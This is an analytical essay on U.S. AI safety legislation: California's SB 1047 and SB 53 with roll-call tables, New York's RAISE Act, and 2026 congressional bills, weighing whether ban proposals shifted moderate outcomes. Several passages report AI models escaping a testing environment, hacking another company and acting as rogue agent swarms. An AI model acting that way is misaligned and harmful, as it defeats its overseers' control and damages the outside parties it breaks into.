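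The change in reception was real, but Sanders may not have caused it. Asterisk attributed Denver's pause to ordinary concerns about land use and electricity and criticized Sanders for presenting it as a victory for AI safety. A mayor with those concerns had reason to act whether or not Sanders was talking about superhuman AI. Sanders himself put land, water and electricity costs first in his statement and the loss of human control near the end.

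Even if Sanders did make moratoriums respectable, that would be a gain for the radical proposal, not a milder one. Better evidence would be a legislator who opposed incident reports in 2025 and supported them in 2026 because the moratorium debate had changed their mind. Neither Sanders nor Jones offered such a case. According to Asterisk, the bill risked tying AI safety to the left, but it might also prompt Democrats to write their own proposals and Republicans to think harder about AI governance than the Trump administration had.

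## California and New York: from the vetoed SB 1047 to the transparency laws

California legislators voted on two frontier AI bills by Senator Scott Wiener in just over a year, so the state's records show who changed sides. The first, SB 1047, passed in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Wiener introduced the second, SB 53, in January 2025, and Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments.

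### What Wiener dropped

SB 53 covers many of the same companies as SB 1047 but imposes much lighter requirements on them. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the official summary prepared for senators before their final vote, describes both bills.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Safety protocol and a means of shutting the model down | No shutdown requirement |
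| Before release | No release if the model posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Publish a transparency report |
| Outside checks | Third-party audits and a new Board of Frontier Models | No audits or board; incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Developers covered | Those spending over $100 million to train a model or $10 million to modify one | Those training with more than 10^26 operations; full duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
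| Largest fine | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047's largest fines would have applied only when a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's limit.

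The bills also differ in what a company can be punished for. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sued a developer for failing to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. SB 53 lets a large developer write its own safety framework, then fines it for failing to publish the framework, making false statements or breaking its own rules. A company that faithfully follows a weak framework can comply with SB 53.

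Wiener kept the whistleblower protections and the plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

### Which companies changed position

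Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047. After the bill passed the legislature, Meta wrote that it would stifle AI development and hurt job growth, according to CalMatters (2024). Anthropic had asked for amendments and, after getting some of them, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, days before the final votes. After Newsom signed the bill, Meta called it a positive step and OpenAI welcomed it. Meta and OpenAI therefore changed their public positions more than Anthropic did, but their approval came too late to influence any legislator.

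Business groups' positions changed much less. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both SB 1047 (CalChamber, 2024) and SB 53, as did TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta. A company can avoid publicly opposing a bill while its trade association lobbies against it, so a lack of public opposition doesn't prove that the company accepted the bill.

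The official list of supporters is also an imperfect guide. It omits Anthropic, even though the Senate's analysts last checked the list the day after the company endorsed the bill.

### The official vote counts

News reports and law firms published several wrong vote counts for these bills. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) gave the Assembly vote on SB 1047 as 41–9, but the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists it as 48–16. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gave the Assembly vote on SB 53 as 45–7, but the official count in the *Assembly Journal* (2025) is 59–7.

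The error in the SB 53 vote count probably came from the Senate's analysts. They printed 45–7 at 10:23 on the night of the vote and noted that the roll call was not yet available. The final record has 14 more votes in favor.

The Senate voted on each bill twice, first to pass it and then to accept the Assembly's amendments. The Senate counts below come from the official legislative histories reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) and *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

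| Vote | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, first passage | 32–1 (May 21, 2024) | 37–0 (May 28, 2025) |
| Assembly | 48–16 (August 28, 2024) | 59–7 (September 12, 2025) |
| Senate, final vote | 30–9 (August 29, 2024) | 29–8 (September 13, 2025) |

The Senate's unanimous vote for SB 53 in May 2025 is weak evidence of support for AI transparency rules, because the Assembly had not yet added the bill's duties on developers. The final Senate votes on SB 53 and SB 1047 are a better comparison, and they were almost identical. Only the Assembly gave SB 53, the weaker bill, noticeably more support.

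### Assembly members who voted on both bills

Fifty-five people were members of the Assembly for both votes. Matching the two roll calls by name gives the following table. (Garcia and Rodriguez appear in both years, but they are different people each time.)

| Vote on SB 1047 | Yes on SB 53 | No on SB 53 | Did not vote on SB 53 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 31 | 0 | 3 | 34 |
| No | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
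| Did not vote | 4 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 40 | 2 | 13 | 55 |

Five members switched from no to yes: the Republicans Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez, and the Democrats Jacqui Irwin, Cottie Petrie-Norris and Avelino Valencia. Nobody switched from yes to no. If each of the five had been equally likely to switch in either direction, all five would have moved the same way about one time in 16. This is modest evidence, and it is weaker still because members influence one another.

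California legislators often deliberately withhold their votes. A bill needs 41 votes to pass the 80-member Assembly, so not voting has the same effect as voting no but leaves no recorded opposition. Of the 15 members who didn't vote on SB 1047, 13 had voted on the bill just before it, and 13 of the 14 who didn't vote on SB 53 had voted on the bill just before that one, so very few of them can have been absent.

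Opposition softened beyond the five members who switched from no to yes. Of the 12 returning members who had voted against SB 1047, another five withheld their votes on SB 53, and only the Republicans Josh Hoover and Greg Wallis voted no again. Seven Democrats had voted against SB 1047 in 2024, but all seven votes against SB 53 came from Republicans, five of them newly elected.

SB 53 received 11 more votes in the Assembly than SB 1047 had, partly because the membership had changed. Six of the additional votes came from returning members and five from seats with new occupants. Comparing only the totals would therefore attribute to persuasion some votes that changed because of elections.

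### What a changed vote can show

A member who opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 may not have changed their mind about anything. They were voting on a different text. Let S(text, year) be support for a given text in a given year. The observed change is then

S(SB 53, 2025) − S(SB 1047, 2024) = [S(SB 53, 2024) − S(SB 1047, 2024)] + [S(SB 53, 2025) − S(SB 53, 2024)]

The first bracket is the effect of asking for less, and the second is the effect of everything else that changed between the votes, including new members, new evidence about AI, pressure from companies and any contrast with the vetoed bill. Nobody voted on SB 53's text in 2024, so the roll calls show only the sum of the two brackets, not the size of each.

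If Dixon would have voted for SB 53 in August 2024 had Wiener offered it instead of SB 1047, her switch belongs entirely to the first bracket, and neither contrast nor new evidence played a part. But the journal would show the same two votes if she had disliked both bills in 2024 and come to see SB 53 as reasonable only after comparing it with SB 1047.

The switches also did not decide whether the bill passed the legislature, since SB 1047 already had seven more votes than it needed in the Assembly. The outcome changed because of Newsom's decision, so any explanation of why California got a law in 2025 has to account for him. SB 53 passed both houses with more than the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, which SB 1047 had lacked in the Assembly, but the legislature hasn't overridden a governor in more than four decades.

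### Whether SB 1047 made SB 53 look mild

If contrast with SB 1047 helped SB 53, we would expect legislators and companies to have compared the two bills, and some of them to have given the comparison as a reason for their support. Such comparisons are easy to find. A California State Assembly committee analysis called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch". Anthropic's endorsement compared the bill's disclosure rules favorably with the previous year's more prescriptive requirements.

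But SB 53 was narrower than SB 1047, so people might write sentences like these either because they are accurate or because SB 1047 made SB 53 seem more moderate by contrast. Evidence for the contrast effect would be a legislator or company that found SB 53 too strict on its own terms but accepted it because SB 1047 had been stricter. Neither the committee's description nor Anthropic's statement provides such a case.

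The phrase "light-touch" is not good evidence either, because supporters used it for both bills, although only one could have blocked the release of a model. Andrews reported in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, written for a privacy professionals' association, that Wiener had used the phrase for SB 1047.

A strong contrast effect should also have raised support in the Senate, where members could compare the same two bills, but the final vote barely changed, from 30–9 for SB 1047 to 29–8 for its successor. Several senators were new, so turnover could have hidden some gains. Still, the Senate result makes it hard to argue that the memory of SB 1047 broadly changed how legislators saw the later bill.

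The contrast between the two bills might have influenced only Newsom. Because he had vetoed the tougher bill, he could sign the weaker one and present himself as balanced. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) announced that the law would "both boost innovation and protect public safety" and praised its "commonsense guardrails", but a governor who simply preferred the new text would have used much the same language.

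### Whether SB 53 passed because it asked for less

If Wiener's later bill gained support because it asked for less than SB 1047, people who had objected to particular parts of SB 1047 should have dropped their objections once he removed those parts. Opponents of any state regulation should have remained opposed. The companies largely fit the first prediction, as do the Democrats who stopped voting no. The business groups that opposed both bills fit the second.

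The two Senate votes on SB 53, in May and September 2025, offer a more direct test. The Senate's membership hardly changed between them, and SB 1047 was still recent at both, but the Assembly added duties for developers before the second vote. Votes against the bill rose from zero to eight. We would expect this if senators were responding to the bill's requirements, although business groups also had more time to lobby and more provisions to oppose.

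SB 1047's history shows that content is only part of the explanation, because a weaker bill can still lose votes if its opponents work harder. Wiener and the Assembly weakened the bill during the summer of 2024, but the number of senators voting against it rose from one to nine as Meta, OpenAI and others campaigned against it.

The trade groups were not satisfied with SB 53 either, though it asked for less than SB 1047. The Senate's analysis of SB 53 quotes a letter from Chamber of Progress, an industry association, which called the definition of catastrophic risk "vague and overreaching" and warned that the bill could drive AI development out of California. The association also objected to a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which Wiener had already replaced with one based on computing operations and revenue. Critics had made similar complaints about SB 1047.

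SB 53 was also easy to comply with. Its sponsors argued that it required little beyond what large developers already did voluntarily. In 2023 and 2024, leading companies had promised several governments that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and by August 2025 the European Union's AI Act required some of the same documentation. For companies that already published a safety framework, SB 53 mostly made existing commitments legally binding.

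### Whether the governor's experts and other events changed minds

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state supreme court. In their final report in June 2025, they favored a "trust but verify" approach and recommended more transparency about safety practices, a system for reporting incidents and protections for whistleblowers. They did not endorse any particular bill.

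Official documents repeatedly credit this report, which suggests that it mattered. The Assembly's analysts wrote that SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", and the same sentence appears in the floor analysis for the full Assembly, the California Legislature's *SB 53*. Wiener's office cited the report in its statement to the Senate. The bill's sponsors went through the report point by point and matched four of its recommendations to provisions of the bill.

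The dates partly support this account. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January, five months before the final report, so the report can't be why he tried again. But the duties on developers entered the bill in the Assembly after the report came out, and they follow its recommendations closely.

Supporters had reason to cite the report whether or not it had persuaded anyone, because it came from Newsom's own experts and he had vetoed the previous bill. According to the Senate analysts' summary, his veto had stressed that regulation must be based on evidence and able to adapt to new technology. Supporters could now tell him that SB 53 met those conditions, which made a second veto harder to justify.

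Li's role probably made the report more useful to legislators, who could draw transparency rules from it without relying on the organizations behind SB 1047. She had publicly opposed that bill in 2024, so opponents would have had trouble dismissing her panel's recommendations as the work of "doomers".

Newsom signed SB 53 even though one of his objections to SB 1047 the year before also applied to it. In his veto message, he had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones could be dangerous too. SB 53 also covers only the largest models. Either the panel had changed his mind about this or the objection had never been decisive.

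Events outside California could also have influenced him. In July 2025, the U.S. Senate voted against a moratorium on state AI laws, which left California free to act, and Congress had passed no national standard to replace a state law. In the statements quoted in the Senate's analysis, neither sponsors nor opponents mention this vote, so its influence is hard to judge.

Of the three explanations, the expert report has the most direct support in the record, and the reduced demands on companies best explain why they relented. These two explanations are hard to separate because the report recommended many of the changes that reduced those demands. The contrast with SB 1047 may also have helped, but every vote and document can be explained without it.

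### Maximalist drafts in the legislative record

The Senate's analysis of SB 53 describes SB 1047 in detail and lists it as the only related bill. It does not mention the Center for AI Policy's model law or any call to pause AI development. The author's statement, the sponsors' arguments and the quoted opposition letter do not compare SB 53 with a licensing law or a ban.

This absence is more striking because the same document lists advocates of far-reaching measures among the bill's supporters, including the Center for AI Policy and the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. Opponents could have used these names to discredit SB 53 by association, but Chamber of Progress instead objected to the bill's definitions, threshold and paperwork.

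Legislative analysts mainly summarize letters and earlier California bills, so they had little reason to discuss a model law for Congress. Lobbyists may also have raised the subject in private meetings. The lack of any mention in the analyses counts against the idea that a maximalist draft was an important part of the public argument over SB 53, but it doesn't rule out an influence that nobody wrote down.

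Legislators would naturally explain a changed vote in floor debate, but they had little time for it. The Assembly voted on SB 53 after 10:11 p.m. on the last scheduled night of the session, according to the journal, and the analysts had printed their provisional count by 10:23. Members also voted on a gambling bill in those 12 minutes. A day earlier, the committee chair had limited testimony to two witnesses on each side, with two minutes each, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

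The Senate votes on SB 1047 are some evidence that the model law did not hurt the bill at first. The Center for AI Policy released the model law in April 2024, while SB 1047 was still in Senate committees. One committee approved SB 1047 by 11–0 on April 23, another by 5–0 on May 16, and the full Senate by 32–1 on May 21. If the model law had quickly reduced support for Wiener's bill, some of those votes should have been closer. The serious opposition came in the summer, along with the companies' campaign.

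Fear of AI catastrophe was more visible in the 2024 debate than in 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) opened with a statement by current and former employees of AI companies warning that losing control of AI systems could lead to human extinction. A year later, the Assembly's analysts opened their account of SB 53 with the veto of SB 1047 and the governor's experts.

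The sponsors also changed. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, whose funding critics had used against SB 1047, was neither a sponsor nor a listed supporter of SB 53. Two other SB 1047 sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, returned as sponsors. Moderates who feared being discredited by association would remove the most criticized group, but the change could also reflect an ordinary shift in the center's priorities. The official analysis gives no reason for it.

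### A concession in sequence

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, with some of the same sponsors, so SB 1047 did not come from a separate radical flank. Wiener asked for a safety duty, Governor Newsom refused, and Wiener came back with a smaller request. This is closer to the door-in-the-face technique than to a flank effect, though by every indication Wiener wanted the first request granted. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations".

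A maximalist model law that an outside group writes to help a moderate bill does not create any of the pressures Newsom faced after vetoing SB 1047. He had a relationship with Wiener, had already refused him, and had publicly committed himself to finding another approach by convening the working group.

SB 1047 was strict enough to provoke a fight but had enough support to pass the legislature and reach Newsom's desk, which no maximalist AI draft has come close to doing. If it had died in its first committee, he would not have had to veto it and explain what he would accept.

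It is also unusually hard to know what would have happened without SB 1047. There would have been no veto and probably no working group, and without the working group's report, SB 53 might have looked quite different or never gained its transparency rules. SB 1047 may therefore have been very important to SB 53's success, mainly by starting the process that produced a text Newsom would sign, even if it didn't make SB 53 look any milder.

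### New York follows California's text

New York's RAISE Act began as the stricter of the two state laws that now exist. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Hochul did not act on the bill until December, after California had enacted SB 53. She signed it on the condition that legislators later pass agreed changes, as New York governors often do. The changes replaced much of the bill with language based on SB 53, removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept a few stricter terms, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, and created an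 office to oversee the developers.

The strict version of RAISE was already awaiting Hochul's decision when California's legislature took its final votes on SB 53, so it could in principle have made SB 53 look mild to companies and to Newsom. SB 53, the more moderate measure, had a clearer influence on RAISE. It gave Hochul a text that another large state had enacted and that major AI companies had publicly accepted. Companies could ask her for one standard in both states without having to argue against regulation.

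Neither contrast nor association explains this well. New York legislators had already passed the stricter bill, so they didn't need a more extreme proposal to make it acceptable. Hochul's amendments addressed objections to the bill's contents. If SB 53 had failed, she would have had to sign the stricter bill, veto it or negotiate a replacement without California's text to copy.

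## Congress in 2026: ban proposals beside the bipartisan safety talks

California and New York finished their laws before either of Senator Bernie Sanders' AI bills existed. In 2026, Congress had sweeping and moderate proposals before it at the same time. In September, a few senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill while Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their proposed ban on superintelligence and then released its text. The talks stalled before the midterm elections.

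| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 25 | Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announce the data center moratorium bill |
| July 23 | Lieu and Moran introduce a "kill switch" bill in the House |
| September 3 | Sanders and Casar announce the superintelligence ban |
| September 10 | First report that a bipartisan Senate safety bill is gaining momentum |
| September 16 | Time for a vote before the election has nearly run out; 20 groups ask the Senate for binding standards |
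| September 23 | Sanders and Casar release the text of the ban |
| September 29 | Senate negotiators say the talks have stalled; Cruz blocks a separate bill from Warner |
| October 7 | Cantwell publishes a framework for federal standards and testing |
| November 3 | Democrats win both houses of Congress |
| November 11 | Casar proposes a narrower ban |

### From the moratorium to the kill switch

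Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez tried to make the data center moratorium look mainstream by citing the people it would restrain. In its announcement, Sanders's office quoted Elon Musk as saying he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. It added that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had spoken in favor of slowing down if others did the same. The bill, however, would have stopped construction in the United States whether or not any other country followed.

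Anton Leicht noted that two moderate Democrats, Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman, rejected the moratorium without offering anything milder. At that point, they therefore had no proposal of their own that could benefit from looking moderate beside it.

In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had a proposal by June, a draft that would preempt state laws for three years. Headlines focused on the criticism that it was too weak. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The draft's supporters needed to win over people who wanted more regulation, and comparing it with the moratorium was unlikely to help.

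The next bipartisan bill, introduced on July 23 by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, was tougher. It would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch", a means of shutting them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use it in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported maximum penalties of $2 million a day for lacking the switch and $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. The higher daily penalty is 20 times the largest fine for a violation of California's SB 53.

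The kill switch bill goes well beyond transparency but isn't maximalist, because it would let companies keep developing AI and let the government stop a particular model only in an emergency. Moderate safety groups welcomed it. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a "commonsense safeguard", and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said it closed a gap in the law. Two years earlier, emergency powers had drawn more criticism than any other part of the Center for AI Policy's model law, but those powers could have stopped the whole industry rather than a single model.

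Lieu and Moran had a more immediate reason to act than the moratorium. The week before, an OpenAI model had escaped its testing environment during an internal test of its hacking abilities and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face. A kill switch directly addresses that kind of escape and has little to do with data center construction.

### What the Senate negotiators considered

The most important talks were in the Senate, among Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week.

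The plan was surprisingly strict for one under discussion by two Republican leaders. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, described three main parts, all still under negotiation:

- Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care", meaning that they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.
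- The federal government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.
- States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

The first two parts of the Senate plan resemble the safety duty and release limits of California's SB 1047 more than the transparency law that replaced it. Two years after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the Republican majority leader was discussing similar ideas for the whole country. The Senate plan fell between a moderate bill and a maximalist one, because developers could proceed without a permit but the government could intervene.

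The third part gave companies something in return. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks. A company that feared a ban might well prefer a duty of care, as the bargaining model predicts. But one federal rule in place of many state rules appeals to a national company even when nobody is proposing a ban, so OpenAI's support is weak evidence that it felt threatened.

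Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, was not among the negotiators. She wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or weapons development. She also opposed a light-touch approach and did not want a weak federal standard to override state laws.

### Why the dates settle nothing

Sanders and Casar announced their proposed superintelligence ban on September 3, and a week later the bipartisan bill was gaining momentum. They released the ban's text on September 23, and six days later the bipartisan talks had stalled. Taken alone, the first sequence would look like good evidence that the proposal helped the bill, and the second that it hurt.

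Events between the two dates weaken the second sequence. On September 11, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described a dispute over how far the bill should go. Cantwell had posted her concerns on X two days earlier, before the report of momentum appeared. On September 15, the second-ranking Senate Republican, John Barrasso, said he didn't expect the discussions to reach a vote during that work period. The next morning, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, wrote that the window for action before the midterms was "essentially shut". Sanders and Casar released their text a week later.

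Some invented numbers show how little the stall can therefore prove. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the ban damaged the talks and that it made no difference. By mid-September a stall was very likely in any case, say 90 percent without damage from the ban and 95 percent with it. Once the stall happens, the probability that the ban did damage is

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51 percent

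which is barely higher than the 50 percent the observer started with. If the talks had been going well, so that a stall was only 30 percent likely without damage and 60 percent likely with it, the same calculation would give 67 percent. A collapse is informative only when people had reason to expect success.

The first sequence has a similar problem, because the ban proposal wasn't the only AI news in early September. Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had gone public with fears about their own products, and Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, credited those warnings with reviving several existing bills. Rozen also mentioned reports of AI agents hacking outside systems. Sanders and Casar called for the ban after a string of AI-powered cyberattacks, according to Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026), in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for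 ban on artificial superintelligence*, so the attacks could have prompted both the ban proposal and the renewed interest in existing bills.

The dates can't rule out that the September 3 announcement did gradual harm that became visible only at the end of the month.

### The reasons for the stall

Cruz, who said he was frustrated, explained the delay by saying, "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress in January. Klobuchar agreed that there would be no committee action before the election.

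The disagreement was over state laws and how much power to give the federal government. Cruz explained his position later that day, when Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Warner's bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with enforceable standards. Developers would give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was at immediate risk. Warner said the bill was as "pared down as possible".

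Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He also wanted a role for "independent judges" and said a federal law must deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". He warned against legislating hastily and described AI development as a race with China. Roll Call quoted nothing from him about a ban or a pause.

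The dispute over preemption began well before the superintelligence ban was proposed. The Senate had rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and Cruz and the Trump administration had favored overriding state laws for two years. Cantwell opposed overriding them unless the federal standard was strong enough. Each side could therefore have refused the other's terms even if Sanders had never written a bill. The senators' own statements support this explanation more than the others, although Cruz's speech was about Warner's bill, not the one he was negotiating.

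Congress also had little time to pass a bill. Rozen reported that the House planned to be in session for only one week before the election, and the Senate for three. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). The short calendar can explain why Congress didn't pass a bill in September, but not why the negotiators had no agreed text, since Thune and Klobuchar were building on a bill they had moved through committee in the previous Congress.

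President Trump's opposition made agreement less useful even if the senators could reach it. He called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Johnson didn't want to act either, and said companies could regulate themselves. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House, and the president's signature, so a Republican senator who took a political risk for the bill had little chance of seeing it become law.

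On September 29, the White House also gave Republicans an alternative to legislation when Trump and leading technology executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It made each company responsible for developing its technology safely and left open whether to write the steps into law later. Johnson praised the industry's principles and promised only further deliberation. If the threat of a ban had made companies willing to accept binding rules, they could have said so then, but the agreement their executives signed was voluntary.

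The talks stalled even though the summer's incidents increased the pressure to pass legislation, so the incidents were not among the causes.

The proposed ban could also have contributed by making Democrats ask for more. A Democrat whose supporters want superintelligence outlawed may find it harder to defend a compromise with Cruz that overrides state laws. The timing fits this explanation, since Cantwell posted her concerns six days after Sanders and Casar announced the ban. But her published objections were about testing, weak standards and state laws, and supporting this explanation would require some evidence that she or Klobuchar had been willing to accept less in August.

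### How the moderate position grew stronger

While the talks were failing, the moderates were asking for more. On September 16, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, ARI (2026) and the others asked for three things in any federal framework:

- The government, and not the companies, should set mandatory and enforceable safety standards.
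- Independent auditors should evaluate advanced models, and companies should have no choice about it.
- Federal rules should be a minimum that states can add to.

The signers called these demands "the minimum threshold" for a federal law. They welcomed companies' progress on transparency but wrote that it would "continue to fall short" without binding standards. Encode, one of the sponsors of SB 53, signed the letter in 2026, a year after that bill became law, and so publicly asked for more than the bill required. It may always have wanted more, since it had also sponsored SB 1047.

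Several bipartisan or mainstream Democratic proposals moved in the same direction.

| Proposal | Date in 2026 | Main requirement or power |
|---|---|---|
| Young bill, co-sponsored by Cantwell (S. 3952) | Early in the year | Voluntary federal testing standards |
| Obernolte and Trahan | June | Public safety frameworks; three years of preemption |
| Lieu and Moran | July | Kill switches and emergency shutdown orders |
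| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | September | Duty of care; power to block releases |
| Warner and Schatz | September | Enforceable standards; access before release |
| Cantwell framework | October | Federal standards, continuous testing and independent audits |

Cantwell is the most useful case because she backed two proposals in 2026. Early in the year, she co-sponsored Republican Todd Young's bill directing a federal center to develop voluntary standards. In October, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), she proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology set standards for frontier models. Government and outside testers would check the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that companies complied. A committee aide said penalties could be civil or criminal.

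A flank effect could explain this. After seven months of argument about moratoriums and bans, mandatory testing might have seemed moderate to Cantwell. The framework also partly overlaps with the ban. It calls for closer oversight of systems that can improve themselves in ways that bypass safety controls, and Sanders and Casar had listed systems' ability to modify their own functions among the "precursor" traits they wanted to prohibit.

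The summer's AI incidents explain these developments at least as well as the ban proposals do. Cantwell's framework refers to AI agents "escaping secure testing environments", as OpenAI's model had done in July. Roll Call linked her change in position to safety concerns that had "increased radically in recent months". The coalition's letter cites the summer's incidents and whistleblowers as its reasons and doesn't mention the ban or the moratorium. Lieu and Moran proposed shutdown orders six weeks before Sanders and Casar announced anything about superintelligence.

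Cantwell's two positions also aren't strictly comparable. Co-sponsoring a Republican's modest bill doesn't mean she would have opposed a stronger one. Young needed a text that both parties could accept, whereas her framework was a statement of Democratic principles. She published it a month before an election that could make her chair of the committee.

Rising support for an unchanged bill would be better evidence, because changes to the bill couldn't explain it. One such bill is the federal testing bill that the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, before either Sanders bill. In September 2026 they asked congressional leaders for a vote on it. If senators who had ignored the bill in 2025 had then voted for it, something other than its contents must have changed their minds. The leaders didn't schedule a vote before the election, and even a vote wouldn't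 have shown whether the proposed ban or the incidents had made the difference. In their letter, the sponsors credited the incidents, writing that hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubts about what such agents could do.

Stronger demands don't necessarily make a law more likely to pass. The coalition insisted on keeping state laws, which was incompatible with what Cruz wanted, so the moderates may have contributed to the stall more directly than Sanders did. If so, a flank effect that made groups bolder would have helped their proposals in public debate but hurt them in negotiation.

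### Who used the ban as a foil

Steinhauser, of the Alliance for Secure AI, gave the clearest example of a moderate positioning himself relative to the ban. When the bill's text came out, he praised its two sponsors for treating the danger as real and pressing their colleagues to legislate, but he said that "a more measured approach is necessary". He didn't endorse the bill, Roll Call reported. The Austrian experiment would support this approach, since he separated his group from the radicals politely enough to keep them as allies.

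The ban does not seem to have changed what Steinhauser wanted. He had praised the kill switch bill in July, and on September 2, the day before Sanders and Casar announced their plan, he had published an article calling for an enforceable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. He could now describe both positions as the measured alternative, but it is unknown whether this made them more attractive to any legislator.

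Representative Ro Khanna, a progressive Democrat from California, also responded to the week's news with a milder proposal, an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". In his statement, as Roll Call quoted it, he neither supported nor criticized the ban.

The closest example of a moderate bill suffering from association with ban proposals involves Speaker Johnson. On September 15, with several safety bills pending, he argued that companies could police themselves and that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because the United States would lose its lead over China. None of the main bipartisan bills contained a moratorium. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) listed bills on published frameworks, testing and kill switches. Johnson answered calls for guardrails with an argument against a halt, treating moderate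 and sweeping proposals as if they were the same.

But Johnson may not have taken the idea of a moratorium from Sanders. He had just said that companies were free to slow down, and by then AI executives and researchers were publicly discussing a slowdown. He also objected to regulation on other grounds and gave no sign that he would have supported a testing bill without the ban. He spread the label to more people, but there is no evidence that this changed a vote.

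Trump directed his attacks at technology executives and foreign governments, who would have been just as visible without the Sanders and Casar bill. In the post calling the danger a hoax, he asked when an industry's leaders had ever before demanded regulation that could bankrupt them. A week later, at the United Nations, he denounced a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

If association with Sanders were politically damaging, two other legislators might have faced criticism for it. Trahan spoke on September 15 at the "Pro-Human AI Assembly", a Washington conference where Sanders and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon also appeared. She said that her bill with Obernolte should "just be the start". Opponents who fear that a transparency law will lead to permits could have quoted that remark against her. But the main complaint, from safety advocates and Democrats, remained that her bill would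 preempt state laws. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had cited her work approvingly the day before the conference.

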